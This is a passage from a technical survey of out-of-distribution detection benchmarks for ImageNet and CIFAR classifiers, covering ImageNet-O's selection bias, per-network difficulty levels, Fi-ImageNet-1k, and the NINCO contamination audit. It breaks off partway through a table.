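The choice of anomalies matters as well as their number. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argued that researchers were choosing anomalies that tested the wrong thing.

### The case against unrelated datasets

The usual anomalies for CIFAR-10, such as noise, house numbers and scenes, differ from its images in more than content. Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should ignore a new camera or compression setting and flag only semantic shifts that matter for the task. For example, a kitchen containing a bed is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should recognise the bed.

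They supported this with a detector that uses no information about objects. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images and treated images with unlikely pixel values as anomalies. The table shows its average precision.

| Anomalies | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 58.1% |
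| LSUN scenes, resized | 99.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 99.2% |
| One CIFAR-10 class left out of training | 11.2% |

Chance average precision is about 50% for the five outside datasets, if they are about as large as the CIFAR-10 test set, and 10% for the last row. The detector does badly on the cropped LSUN images because most of them are plain patches whose colours also occur in CIFAR-10, but just measuring how many edges each image contains gave an average precision of about 87.5% on them.

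The last row is the kind of test Ahmed and Courville recommend. They train ten classifiers on CIFAR-10, leaving out a different class each time and using it as the anomalies. All the images then come from the same source, and the pixel detector is barely better than chance. MSP averages 34.9%, ranging from 14% when the unknown class is automobiles to 49% when it is deer. The classifiers are all about 96% accurate on their known classes.

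Ahmed and Courville also test finer distinctions with groups of similar ImageNet classes. MSP scores 23.9% when the anomalies are one of twelve breeds of hound (chance 8.3%) and 21.2% when they are one of six kinds of spider (chance 16.7%). Each of these tests has only 50 anomalies, so results for single classes are imprecise. Some shortcuts also remain, since most of the ringneck snake photographs show the snake in a person's hand and a detector could respond to the hand. Ahmed and Courville therefore advise leaving out each class in turn instead of relying on one split.

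They report average precision rather than AUROC because normal images far outnumber anomalies in their tests. But they also assume that catching anomalies matters more than avoiding false positives, which is a reason to measure performance at high recall instead.

The problem they described has lasted. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) blames an inflated gain in OOD detection on the identity of the datasets.

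### The making of ImageNet-O

Leaving out classes removes most differences in source, but it requires a new classifier for every test. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) wanted a hard test for existing classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the standard collection with 1,000 classes. They used adversarial filtration, keeping only unmodified images that a chosen model gets wrong. This is meant to discard images a model can handle with a simple shortcut, such as recognising a cow by the green pasture behind it.

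They built their anomaly set, ImageNet-O, in four steps:

1. They chose 200 of the 1,000 classes as the known ones, including goldfish, banjo and pretzel.
2. They took ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that other papers call ImageNet-21K, and removed all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. The rest of its images come from the same collection process as ImageNet-1K, so they differ in content but little in style.
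3. They ran a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the remaining images and kept those that it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence.
4. Graduate students who had memorised the classes picked 2,000 clear images by hand.

The known classes include triceratops, for example, and the anomalies include the similar-looking *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

ImageNet-O measures how well detectors identify objects from unknown classes. Its companion set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images of known classes that ResNet-50 networks misclassify, and it measures classification accuracy when known objects look different.

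### The metric and the original results

Hendrycks and colleagues score ImageNet-O by AUPR, with anomalies as the positive class and MSP as the detector. They cite Saito and Rehmsmeier for the metric and give little further argument for it, but they say they use few anomalies because anomalies are rarer. The ID set has 10,000 images, made up of 50 validation images from each of the 200 known classes. With 2,000 anomalies, chance AUPR is 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%. The Outlier Exposure tests also use one anomaly for every five ID images.

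If every anomaly ranked below every ID image, precision at the $i$-th anomaly would be $i/(10{,}000+i)$. Averaging this over 2,000 anomalies gives the lowest possible AUPR, about 9%. An AUPR of 16% is therefore close to random ranking and some way above this minimum.

The table gives some of the original results. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the networks date from 2021 or earlier.

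| Network | AUPR |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with a confidence branch | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs of places | 14.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| *Chance* | *16.7%* |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 21.9% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 24.8% |

Larger networks and newer designs helped somewhat, but the best result was only eight points above chance. Other anomaly scores hardly helped. MaxLogit, the largest logit, lowered AUPR from 16.1% to 15.8% on one network and raised it from 20.5% to 20.6% on another. Across more than ten networks, it was slightly worse than MSP.

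Training a ResNet-50 to predict how an image had been rotated made no difference on ImageNet-O either. Its AUPR was 16.2% before and after. Ahmed and Courville had found that a similar extra task raised average precision from 34.9% to 40.2% in their CIFAR-10 tests, where the anomalies were left-out classes.

The gain from pretraining on ImageNet-21K needs a caveat, because the anomalies come from that collection, so the network has already learned from images of their classes. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against such training because they say it makes the test trivial. Their own result suggests that the test is not trivial for MSP, whose score of 21.9% is still very low.

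### What selection does to the scores

The network that selected the images is almost certain to perform poorly on them, because MSP was both the selection rule and the anomaly score in the test. The selection excluded any anomaly that the network gave a low MSP and would therefore have detected.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that two equally good networks both have an AUROC of 85% on a large pool of candidate anomalies, and that their scores follow bell curves of equal width. A researcher keeps the 5% of candidates on which one of the networks is most confident. That network's AUROC falls to 29% on the selected images. The AUROC of the other network depends on how closely the two networks' confidence agrees on the anomalies:

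| Correlation with the selecting network | AUROC on the selected anomalies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 1 (the selecting network itself) | 29% |

The network used to select the test images can therefore score below chance on them and still perform well on ordinary anomalies. Poor results for other networks are more informative, because if each network were overconfident on different images, selecting images with one ResNet-50 would not lower the others' scores.

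Ten of the 27 networks in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* score below chance, including AlexNet (15.4%) and SqueezeNet (15.3%), whose designs are quite different from ResNet-50's. ResNet-18 scores 15.2%, lower than ResNet-50's 16.2%. The ResNet-50 that was scored also seems to be a newly trained copy rather than the one used to select the images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A, 2.17%, matches that of a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch, and they say that the networks they compare took no part in creating the sets. ResNet-50's score is therefore also evidence that errors transfer, at least between two training runs of one design.

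These results are good evidence that image classifiers share weaknesses. They are weaker evidence of how much the selection added to the difficulty, because Hendrycks and colleagues give no AUPR for a random sample of ImageNet-22K images. The anomalies have the same style as the known images, which could make even unselected ones hard to detect. Selecting for high confidence also favours images that do contain a known object, and ImageNet-O has some of these.

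The calculation also suggests that, of two equally able networks not used in the selection, the one more similar to the selecting network will score lower. Some of DeiT-base's lead over ResNet-152 could therefore arise because its design is less like ResNet-50's. Similarity probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because AUPR also rises with size among the DeiT networks, from 17.4% to 20.9% to 24.8%.

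### Difficulty levels for each network

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, object that ImageNet-O is strongly biased because it defines hard images by what was hard for ResNet-50 with MSP. When they measured the AUROC of 525 ImageNet classifiers on it, ResNet-50 came last and many other networks did quite well. (Several networks rank below ResNet-50 in the original results, but those use AUPR and only 200 known classes.) They also note that ImageNet-O contains only hard anomalies, which may not suit every application.

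Their alternative builds a separate set of tests for every combination of network and confidence score. It starts from the roughly 20,000 classes of ImageNet-21K that are not in ImageNet-1K. Galil and colleagues first remove classes that overlap with a known one. For example, "bear" goes because "brown bear" is known, and "pool table" goes because its photographs tend to show pool balls, which are also known. Each remaining class needs at least 200 images. The procedure is then as follows:

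1. Take 200 images of each class, and put 150 aside for estimating difficulty and 50 for testing.
2. Calculate the network's average confidence on the 150 images. This is the severity of the class, and a high value means that the class should be hard to detect.
3. Sort the classes by severity and form every group of 1,000 neighbouring classes in the sorted list.
4. Choose eleven of these groups, evenly spaced from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
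5. Calculate AUROC for each group, using its 50,000 test images as anomalies and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as ID images.

If 10,000 classes remained after the filtering, there would be 9,001 overlapping groups, and level 5 would be the one in the middle. At level 10, the networks score near chance, but an individual test image can still be easy because the method selects whole classes, using images that it does not use again. In ImageNet-O, every image had to pass the confidence filter.

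Galil and colleagues report several findings for the 525 classifiers, mostly with MSP:

- A group of vision transformers did best, and one of them, ViT-L/32-384, led at every level.
- Knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, improved detection more than the other training methods they compared at most levels above 3.
- Classification accuracy correlated with AUROC at levels 0 to 8, with rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.73. Among the most accurate fifth of networks, the correlation was only 0.34 to 0.43.
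- The best version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and had no specific training on ImageNet, had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other networks. At level 10 it was below the median.
- ODIN improved most networks but harmed others. For ViT-L/32-384 it added 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10.
- MaxLogit harmed most networks but improved ViT-L/32-384 by 10.6%.

The MaxLogit result helps explain its failure on ImageNet-O. The tests there used mostly convolutional networks, and the score's effect depends on the network.

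Pretraining on ImageNet-21K also improved detection, and at levels 0 to 3 it helped more than distillation. But all the anomalies come from ImageNet-21K, so this comparison has the same problem as the one on ImageNet-O. This problem may also affect the vision transformers' success, since at least one of the successful training methods uses ImageNet-21K.

The strongest support for the objection to ImageNet-O is that most anomaly classes appeared at each of the eleven levels for at least one network, so a class can be among the easiest for one classifier and among the hardest for another. A few classes were exceptions. The viceroy butterfly, for example, looks almost exactly like the monarch, a known class, and every network labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

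Galil and colleagues conclude that the best networks tend to stay the same across levels, so a few levels are usually enough for choosing one. This is true of neighbouring levels, but the rank correlation is only 0.58 between levels 5 and 10 and 0.38 between levels 0 and 10. Results on easy anomalies are therefore a poor guide to choosing a network for very hard ones.

### Whether separate tests allow a fair comparison

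Giving each network its own test removes the bias towards one of them, but it also means that the networks face different anomalies. Galil and colleagues defend comparisons at level 10 with a short argument. Let $Z$ be the hardest group for network A and $K$ the hardest group for network B, and suppose that A does better on its own hardest group than B does on its own. Since A does at least as well on any other group as on $Z$,

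$$\text{AUROC}(A, K) \ge \text{AUROC}(A, Z) > \text{AUROC}(B, K)$$

Network A therefore beats network B on the same anomalies, those in $K$. A mirror-image argument works for the easiest groups at level 0.

The argument holds only if the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which is not always true. Suppose a network gives every ID image a confidence of 0.80 and every picture of a kite 0.75. It gives half the pictures of lamps 0.95 and the other half 0.35. Kites have the higher average confidence, 0.75 against 0.65, so the method treats them as harder. But the network's AUROC is 100% on kites and 50% on lamps.

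Sorting classes by their AUROC on the estimation images could fix this. When all classes have the same number of test images, a group's AUROC is the average of its classes' AUROCs, so the 1,000 classes with the lowest values would form the hardest group, apart from estimation error.

Even then, the conclusion is narrow. In the invented example below, P and Q are two groups of anomalies.

| | AUROC on P | AUROC on Q | Average |
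|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Network B | 98% | 55% | 76.5% |

Network A scores 60% on its hardest group, P, and network B scores 55% on its hardest group, Q, so A comes out ahead when the two are compared at the hardest level. A also beats B on Q, as the argument requires. But B is far better on P and better on average, so most users would prefer it unless they expected mainly anomalies like those in Q.

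No such argument exists for levels 1 to 9, where a difference in AUROC could come from the networks or from the anomalies. Averages over all eleven levels are probably safer, because they cover much of the same pool of classes for every network. Testing every network on that whole pool would be a simpler way to compare them. The separate levels are better suited to describing one network, for instance how far its performance drops on the anomalies that are hardest for it to detect.

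### Recent scores on ImageNet-O

Researchers still use ImageNet-O. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses it as one of eight datasets to compare 3,000 vision transformer designs. Recent networks score much better on ImageNet-O than the networks first tested on it. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each. The table gives each classifier's best result, with miss rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

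| Classifier | Trained on ImageNet-21K labels | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 69.2% | 79.5% |
| SwinV2-B | yes | 38.4% | 91.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 32.8% | 93.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 31.9% | 93.6% |
| DINOv2-g | no | 30.6% | 93.4% |
| DINOv3-7B | no | 30.6% | 92.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | yes | 22.7% | 94.7% |
| EVA02-L | yes | 18.0% | 95.8% |

These figures are not comparable with the AUPRs above because both the metrics and the ID images differ. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 48,365 ID images from all 1,000 classes, which would put chance AUPR at about 4%. They also picked the best detector by its results on the test anomalies, so their scores are somewhat optimistic.

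Five of the eight classifiers, including the two best, learned from ImageNet-21K labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not, but they still have AUROCs of about 93%, so those labels can't be the only reason for the improvement. Both learned general features from very large collections of unlabelled images, and only their final layer was trained on ImageNet-1K.

ResNet-50's AUROC of 79.5% is surprisingly high, given that a network of the same design was used to select the images. The likely reason is that the selection worked against MSP, while most of the 21 detectors measure something else. This ResNet-50 may also have different weights from the network used for selection. On EVA02-L, the best results came from *Mahalanobis++* (2025), which scales the network's feature vectors to the same length and then measures their distance from the training classes.

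However, ImageNet-O is still unusually hard for ResNet-50. Among the 14 older anomaly sets that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, it has the second-highest miss rate for ResNet-50 but only the fifth- to eighth-highest for the other seven classifiers. For EVA02-L, the Describable Textures Dataset has a higher miss rate (21.2%) than ImageNet-O, although nobody selected its images to fool a network. These results, which use a different metric and a wide range of detectors, support the objection by Galil and colleagues.

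Models that match images with text do worse on ImageNet-O without ImageNet-specific training. Eight of them had an average miss rate of 60.8% with a version of MSP. Giving the models a long list of names for possible unknown objects, drawn from a dictionary and a language model, lowered the average to 47.6%.

### Hard and generated test sets from 2025 and 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues' main contribution is a new hard set, Fi-ImageNet-1k, built from human labelling mistakes instead of a classifier's mistakes. Some images in the ImageNet-1K validation set have wrong labels, and a few of these show objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. A recent project that relabelled all 50,000 images could not assign 2,597 of them to any class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people examine each of these, and a third joined when the two disagreed. The annotators saw a language model's description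 of the image, the results of a reverse image search, and the known classes most easily confused with the image. They accepted an image as an anomaly only if they could name what it showed.

The selection left 655 anomalies from 522 classes. One image shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, but was originally labeled as an electric ray. Because the anomalies were collected through the same process as the in-distribution images, a detector has little chance to exploit differences in source.

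For all eight classifiers, Fi-ImageNet-1k had a higher miss rate than any of the 14 older sets, by 7 to 18 percentage points. Its lowest miss rate was 64.4%, for DINOv3-7B, and its highest AUROC was 84.2%, for EVA02-L. ImageNet-O has one of the highest miss rates only for ResNet-50. Choosing images without regard to one network's confidence seems to have produced a set that is hard for all eight. Part of the difficulty may come from the training data. If the training images contain similar mistakes, a classifier has learned to label such a fish an electric ray, and its high confidence is consistent with its training.

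With 655 images, the standard error of a miss rate is at most about two percentage points, which is small compared with most gaps between datasets. The large number of classes also helps. Anomalies make up only 1.3% of the test set, so at a miss rate of 65% and a false alarm rate of 5%, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

The lowest miss rate on the set among models that match images with text was 51.2% when the models could use lists of possible unknown objects. It fell to 6.0% when the researchers supplied the true names of the anomalies. A user would not have those names, but the result suggests that the models can distinguish most of the objects when given the right words.

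Image generators can also produce unusual pictures, but three recent sets of generated images contain known classes, so they test classification under covariate shift and not the detection of unknown objects. *GenSyn10* (2026) has 60,000 images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, generated from prompts at several levels of difficulty. *CNS-Bench* (2025) generates images of ImageNet classes with gradually stronger changes in appearance. ImageNet-D keeps only hard examples, as ImageNet-A does. *BOOD* (2025) generates anomalies, but uses them to train a detector.

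A generated anomaly set would also need checking, because generated images do not always match their prompts. *CNS-Bench* filtered its images automatically and then ran a user study, which found that 1% of the remaining images did not show the intended class. The corresponding error in an anomaly set would be an image that shows a known class.

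## Audits of test images for known objects

Images of known classes also turn up in ordinary OOD test sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, drew about 400 random images from each of the usual OOD sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers and looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They counted an image as ID if any such object was visible, even in the background, and excluded unclear images from the calculation.

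| Test set | Contents | Images with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | scenes of 50 kinds | 59.5% |
| Species | 1,316 species of living things | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the known ones | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the known ones | 41.6% |
| Test images of Galil and colleagues | filtered ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 1,000 random ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
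| 360 open-set classes | classes from an older ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) uses distance in WordNet, the dictionary database behind ImageNet's class names, to measure how close classes are. Its test images still include known objects, with more in the easy half than in the hard half. OpenImage-O, one of the two cleanest sets, consists of images that human labellers had individually judged to be OOD.

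These are estimates from small samples. For SSB-hard, the 95% interval runs from roughly 37% to 47%.

### Two kinds of contamination

Bitterwolf and colleagues call contamination categorical when a whole class in the OOD set falls under a known class. For example, Places has a hayfield class, and hay is a known class. Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with the known class mushroom. SSB-hard and SSB-easy include classes such as rainbow lorikeet, which falls under the known class lorikeet.

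Incidental contamination is harder to find because the label does not indicate it. A photograph labelled "sky" may show a plane, one labelled "table knife" a plate, and one labelled "striped" a zebra.

Removing the 1,000 known classes from ImageNet-21K by name leaves many known objects behind. Using WordNet's links to find related classes also misses some. For example, "police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet, but most of its images show German shepherds, a known class. Galil and colleagues filtered their classes for overlaps but kept "orange tree", although "orange" is a known class. Their method may also concentrate such mistakes in the hardest tests, because it ranks classes by the classifier's average confidence, which should be high for images of oranges.

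Contamination can make a better classifier look worse. One image shows a flying fox, a large bat, in front of some oranges. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence above the detection threshold, so the image was scored as a missed anomaly. A ResNet-50 labelled the same image a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was below the threshold, so the image was scored as a detected anomaly. The same thing happened with a photograph of an empty desert road, where only the transformer recognised a pole at the roadside.

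### The highest score a perfect detector can expect

Let $p$ be the share of images in the OOD set that are really ID. Let $A$ be the AUROC on the genuine anomalies, and let $A_K$ be the probability that one of the mislabelled images scores higher than a random image from the ID test set. The measured AUROC is the weighted average

$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p)\,A + p\,A_K$$

A perfect detector ranks every genuine anomaly above every ID image, so $A = 1$. If it treats the mislabelled images like any other ID images, each has an even chance of outranking a random one, so $A_K = 1/2$. Then

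$$\text{AUROC} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

A perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 79% on SSB-hard, where $p = 0.416$, 70% on Places, 90% on ImageNet-O and 99% on the iNaturalist plants. An AUROC of 75% on SSB-hard could therefore come from a nearly perfect detector, although it would be only fair on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale.

Contamination also shrinks real differences between detectors and can reverse them. If two detectors both have $A_K = 1/2$, a 5-point difference on genuine anomalies becomes a 2.9-point difference on SSB-hard. The order can reverse if the weaker detector has a higher $A_K$ because it often fails to recognise known objects. For example, if the better detector has an $A$ of 95% and an $A_K$ of 50%, and the weaker one has an $A$ of 90% and an $A_K$ of 60%, the better detector scores 76.3% on SSB-hard and the weaker one 77.5%.

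The effect of mislabelled images on FPR95 depends on which version a paper uses. One version measures the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. A perfect detector would also accept 95% of the mislabelled images at that threshold, so its miss rate on SSB-hard would be about 40%. The other version, which measures false alarms at the threshold that flags 95% of the anomaly set, is affected much more. Genuine anomalies make up only 58.4% of SSB-hard, so a perfect detector would have to flag 88% of the mislabelled images to reach 95%, and it would flag about 88% of ordinary ID images as well. On a set with less than 5% contamination, such as OpenImage-O, it could reach 95% by flagging only genuine anomalies.

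The error carries over to precision calculated for a realistic base rate. A detector that catches every anomaly but wrongly flags 5% of ID images has a precision of 17% when there is one anomaly per 100 ID images. On SSB-hard, its measured true positive rate would be only 60.5%, and its calculated precision would be 11%.

A detector can exceed these limits of $1 - p/2$ if it scores images with known objects as more anomalous than ordinary ID images, which can happen because the known objects in OOD sets can be small, half hidden or in unusual surroundings. To reach an AUROC of 95% on ImageNet-O, for example, a detector that made no mistakes on the genuine anomalies would have to rank the images with known objects as more anomalous than about 75% of ordinary ID images on average.

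### Scores before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated and unclear images from their samples and tested the detectors again. One comparison used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, with either MSP or the Mahalanobis detector. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's feature vector is from the nearest class average, adjusting for how the features vary and correlate. The table gives miss rates in percent.

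| | Places, before | Places, after | Species, before | Species, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5 | 39.9 | 66.2 | 40.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3 | 32.0 | 49.5 | 16.3 |
| Difference | 1.2 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 24.4 |

Both detectors were much better than they had appeared on the original test sets, and Mahalanobis's advantage over the other was larger. More than 85% of the Species images that Mahalanobis had apparently missed contained known objects.

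Calculations from the reported percentages show that the gap widened for different reasons on the two sets. On Places, Mahalanobis missed about 12 fewer genuine anomalies than MSP but accepted about seven more of the images that the cleaning removed, which fits the argument that contamination penalises better detectors. On Species, Mahalanobis accepted only 75% of the removed images, compared with 86% for MSP, so contamination did not penalise it. The gap before cleaning was smaller on Species only because the two detectors differed less on the removed images than on the genuine anomalies.

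Cleaning made less difference on ImageNet-O, where the miss rate with MSP fell from 67.8% to 62.8%. Most of the dataset's difficulty for this classifier therefore comes from genuine anomalies.

For a pretrained ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) with MSP on SSB-hard, the appendix lists miss rates of 77.1% on the full sample and 51.0% on the cleaned one. The first figure seems to cover only the removed images. The percentages in its column are all multiples of 1/192 and those in the cleaned column are multiples of 1/208, which suggests that 192 images were removed from a sample of 400 and 208 were kept. Combining the two groups gives a miss rate of 63.5% before cleaning, so cleaning lowers the rate by about 12 points instead of 26.

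### How NINCO was built

NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", is the clean test set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built in response. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species, seven from a collection of food photographs, and the rest from several other datasets and websites. The procedure had two stages:

1. They chose a candidate class and checked it against WordNet definitions, the iNaturalist taxonomy and Wikipedia. They rejected it if it matched any of the names listed for a known class. The Sumatran orangutan failed this check because "orangutan" is one of the names of a known class, even though the scientific name listed beside it refers only to the Bornean species.
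2. They looked at every image in the class themselves. As a reminder of the 1,000 known classes, the screen showed a vision transformer's five most likely labels for the image. They removed the image if a known object was even partly visible, if they were unsure, or if the intended object was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks.

They also released 2,715 checked images from eleven older test sets. Researchers who still use those sets can compare the original and cleaned results.

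Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend calculating the miss rate separately for each of the 64 classes, then reporting the average, the distribution and the individual values. The average gives a class with 31 images the same weight as one with 176. The individual values let readers choose the classes that matter to them and see whether a new detector improves on most classes or only a few.

### Detector results on NINCO

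The table shows average percentage miss rates on NINCO for some of the study's 28 models. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. Relative Mahalanobis subtracts an image's distance to the average of all training images from its distance to the nearest class average. The cosine detector compares the direction of an image's feature vector with the directions of the class averages.

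| Classifier | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | MSP | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | yes | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 46.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | yes | 47.2 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| SwinV2-B | yes | 51.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| ViT-B | no | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 64.7 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 72.4 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

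Mahalanobis on the pretrained ViT-B was the best combination of detector and classifier, but on SwinV2-B and ResNet-50 the same detector was worse than MSP. Relative Mahalanobis and the cosine methods improved on MSP more consistently. Testing a detector on only one classifier can therefore be misleading.

More accurate classifiers tended to have lower miss rates with MSP, but this relationship disappeared when each classifier was paired with its best detector. The type of pretraining mattered more, and classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K generally gained the most from feature-based detectors.

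With the pretrained ViT-B, the detectors also ranked differently on NINCO than on the older sets. Mahalanobis replaced ViM in first place, and relative Mahalanobis rose from sixth to second. Cleaning may explain part of this, but NINCO also has different classes.

The best combination's miss rate averaged 27.5% but varied widely between classes. It missed no California pitcher plants, but it missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which the classifier often labelled as bagels. However, a vision transformer trained on the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the fur seal images as fur seals and only 6% as sea lions, so the images contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

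### Plain black and white images

Bitterwolf and colleagues provide 17 unit tests alongside NINCO, each with 400 synthetic images of one simple kind. The images include random noise, coloured stripes, blurred blobs, shuffled pixels, and plain black, white or grey. A camera fault or a covered lens could produce some of these. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. They recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately, because a serious failure on black images would hardly affect an average over many classes.

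Several detectors that did well on photographs failed these tests. The next table gives the percentage of synthetic images that two classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21K accepted as in-distribution.

| Classifier and detector | Black | White | Shades of grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B, Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ViT-B, ViM | 0 | 100 | 46 | 0 |
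| ConvNeXt-B, MSP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

ViM was among the best detectors for ConvNeXt-B on NINCO, but it accepted every black, white and grey image. Mahalanobis, relative Mahalanobis and ViM each failed more than one unit test on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers in this part of the study, while the two cosine methods did so on only seven.

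Cosine detectors therefore seem safer where blank images are likely. Mahalanobis on the pretrained ViT-B is an exception among the feature-based combinations, because it passed all 17 tests and had the lowest miss rate on NINCO.

Users can choose a limit other than the suggested 10%. The choice hardly matters for the two tests that use black and white images. Each test in effect repeats a single example, since the 400 images differ only in size and file format, and the detectors in the table accepted either all of them or none.

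### What the audit leaves to judgement

Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the 64 classes by hand for variety and difficulty, noting that nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter. More than half the classes are species of living things. The miss rates of the best combination have a standard deviation of about 29 points across classes. If the classes were a random sample, the standard error of the average would be about 3.7 points, however many images each class had. Because they were hand-picked, the average describes only these 64 classes, and a different choice could give quite a different number.

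A clean test set is not necessarily very hard. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that, for EVA02-L, the lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k is 3.8 times the lowest on NINCO.

The checks rely on the judgement of the people who built NINCO, who argue that doing the work themselves made the decisions more consistent than outsourcing would have. But careful annotators can disagree about whether an image contains a known object. When Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k, they re-examined 474 images that an earlier project had marked as showing no ImageNet-1K class. They confirmed only 205 as OOD and found a known object in another 197. The remaining 72 were still ambiguous. These images were unusually difficult, so the rate of disagreement on NINCO should be lower, though probably not zero.

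The five labels on the screen may also have had a small effect. They would have helped the annotators find known objects that the vision transformer recognised, so the known objects it missed were more likely to stay in the set. This would favour that transformer and classifiers with similar weaknesses, because flagging images of those objects as out-of-distribution would be scored as correct.

The strict rule that any visible known object makes an image ID is open to question. Zhang and colleagues define an image as OOD if its true class is not on the list, and most people would say that the true class of the flying fox photograph is "flying fox". A wildlife researcher would probably want a detector to flag the photograph and would have little use for the label "orange". The strict rule makes more sense if the classifier's job is to name any object it finds. The contamination rates combine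 categorical and incidental cases, so they are upper estimates for a reader who rejects the strict rule. The images of hayfields and lorikeets would be errors under either rule.

The strict rule also excludes many cluttered scenes. This makes NINCO less ambiguous to score but less representative of ordinary camera images, in which known and unknown objects often appear together.

### Later audits

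In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) audited what they believed to be the only OOD benchmark for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. The benchmark counts every box drawn on its OOD images as an error, because those images are supposed to contain no known objects. The researchers found people in them, as well as dining tables on which the original annotators had labelled only the food and cutlery. The benchmark therefore penalised detectors that correctly found a person.

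Montoya and colleagues automatically removed images labelled with known classes, then checked the rest by hand. They also found that AUROC and FPR95 leave out unknown objects the detector misses entirely, which cleaning cannot fix. In one combination of datasets, a widely used object detector drew no box on 59% of the OOD images, so the scores covered only the other 41%. Their replacement benchmark adds measures of how many unknown objects a system finds, misses or mistakes for known ones. In their results, systems found unknown objects more easily when the objects resembled known classes, but also mistook them for known objects more often.

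The 655 anomalies in Fi-ImageNet-1k are examples of the reverse problem, unknown objects in the ID set. The candidate images also included 962 that Rozumnyi and colleagues judged to be ID and 980 that they could not classify as ID or OOD. Even if all 980 were OOD, OOD images would make up only about 3% of the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set. They would therefore affect a typical benchmark much less than the known objects in SSB-hard do.

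Researchers have continued to use contaminated sets since the 2023 audit. Zhang and colleagues use SSB-hard and NINCO as near-OOD tests in their shared benchmark. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) also tests on both and calls NINCO noise-free. *probly* (2026), a paper on software for uncertainty in machine learning, describes the classes in SSB-hard as disjoint from those in ImageNet-1K, although two fifths of the audited images contained a known object.

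### Unknown classes in the pretraining data

NINCO has the same weakness as ImageNet-O. Most of its supposedly unknown classes, including fur seals, scissors and staplers, occur in ImageNet-21K, so classifiers pretrained on that collection have probably already been exposed to them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested whether this explains the success of pretrained classifiers. They compared nine NINCO classes that have no counterpart in ImageNet-21K, such as fireworks and high heels, to the other 55. The table shows average miss rates with the Mahalanobis detector, in percent.

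| Classifier | Nine classes without overlap | Other 55 classes |
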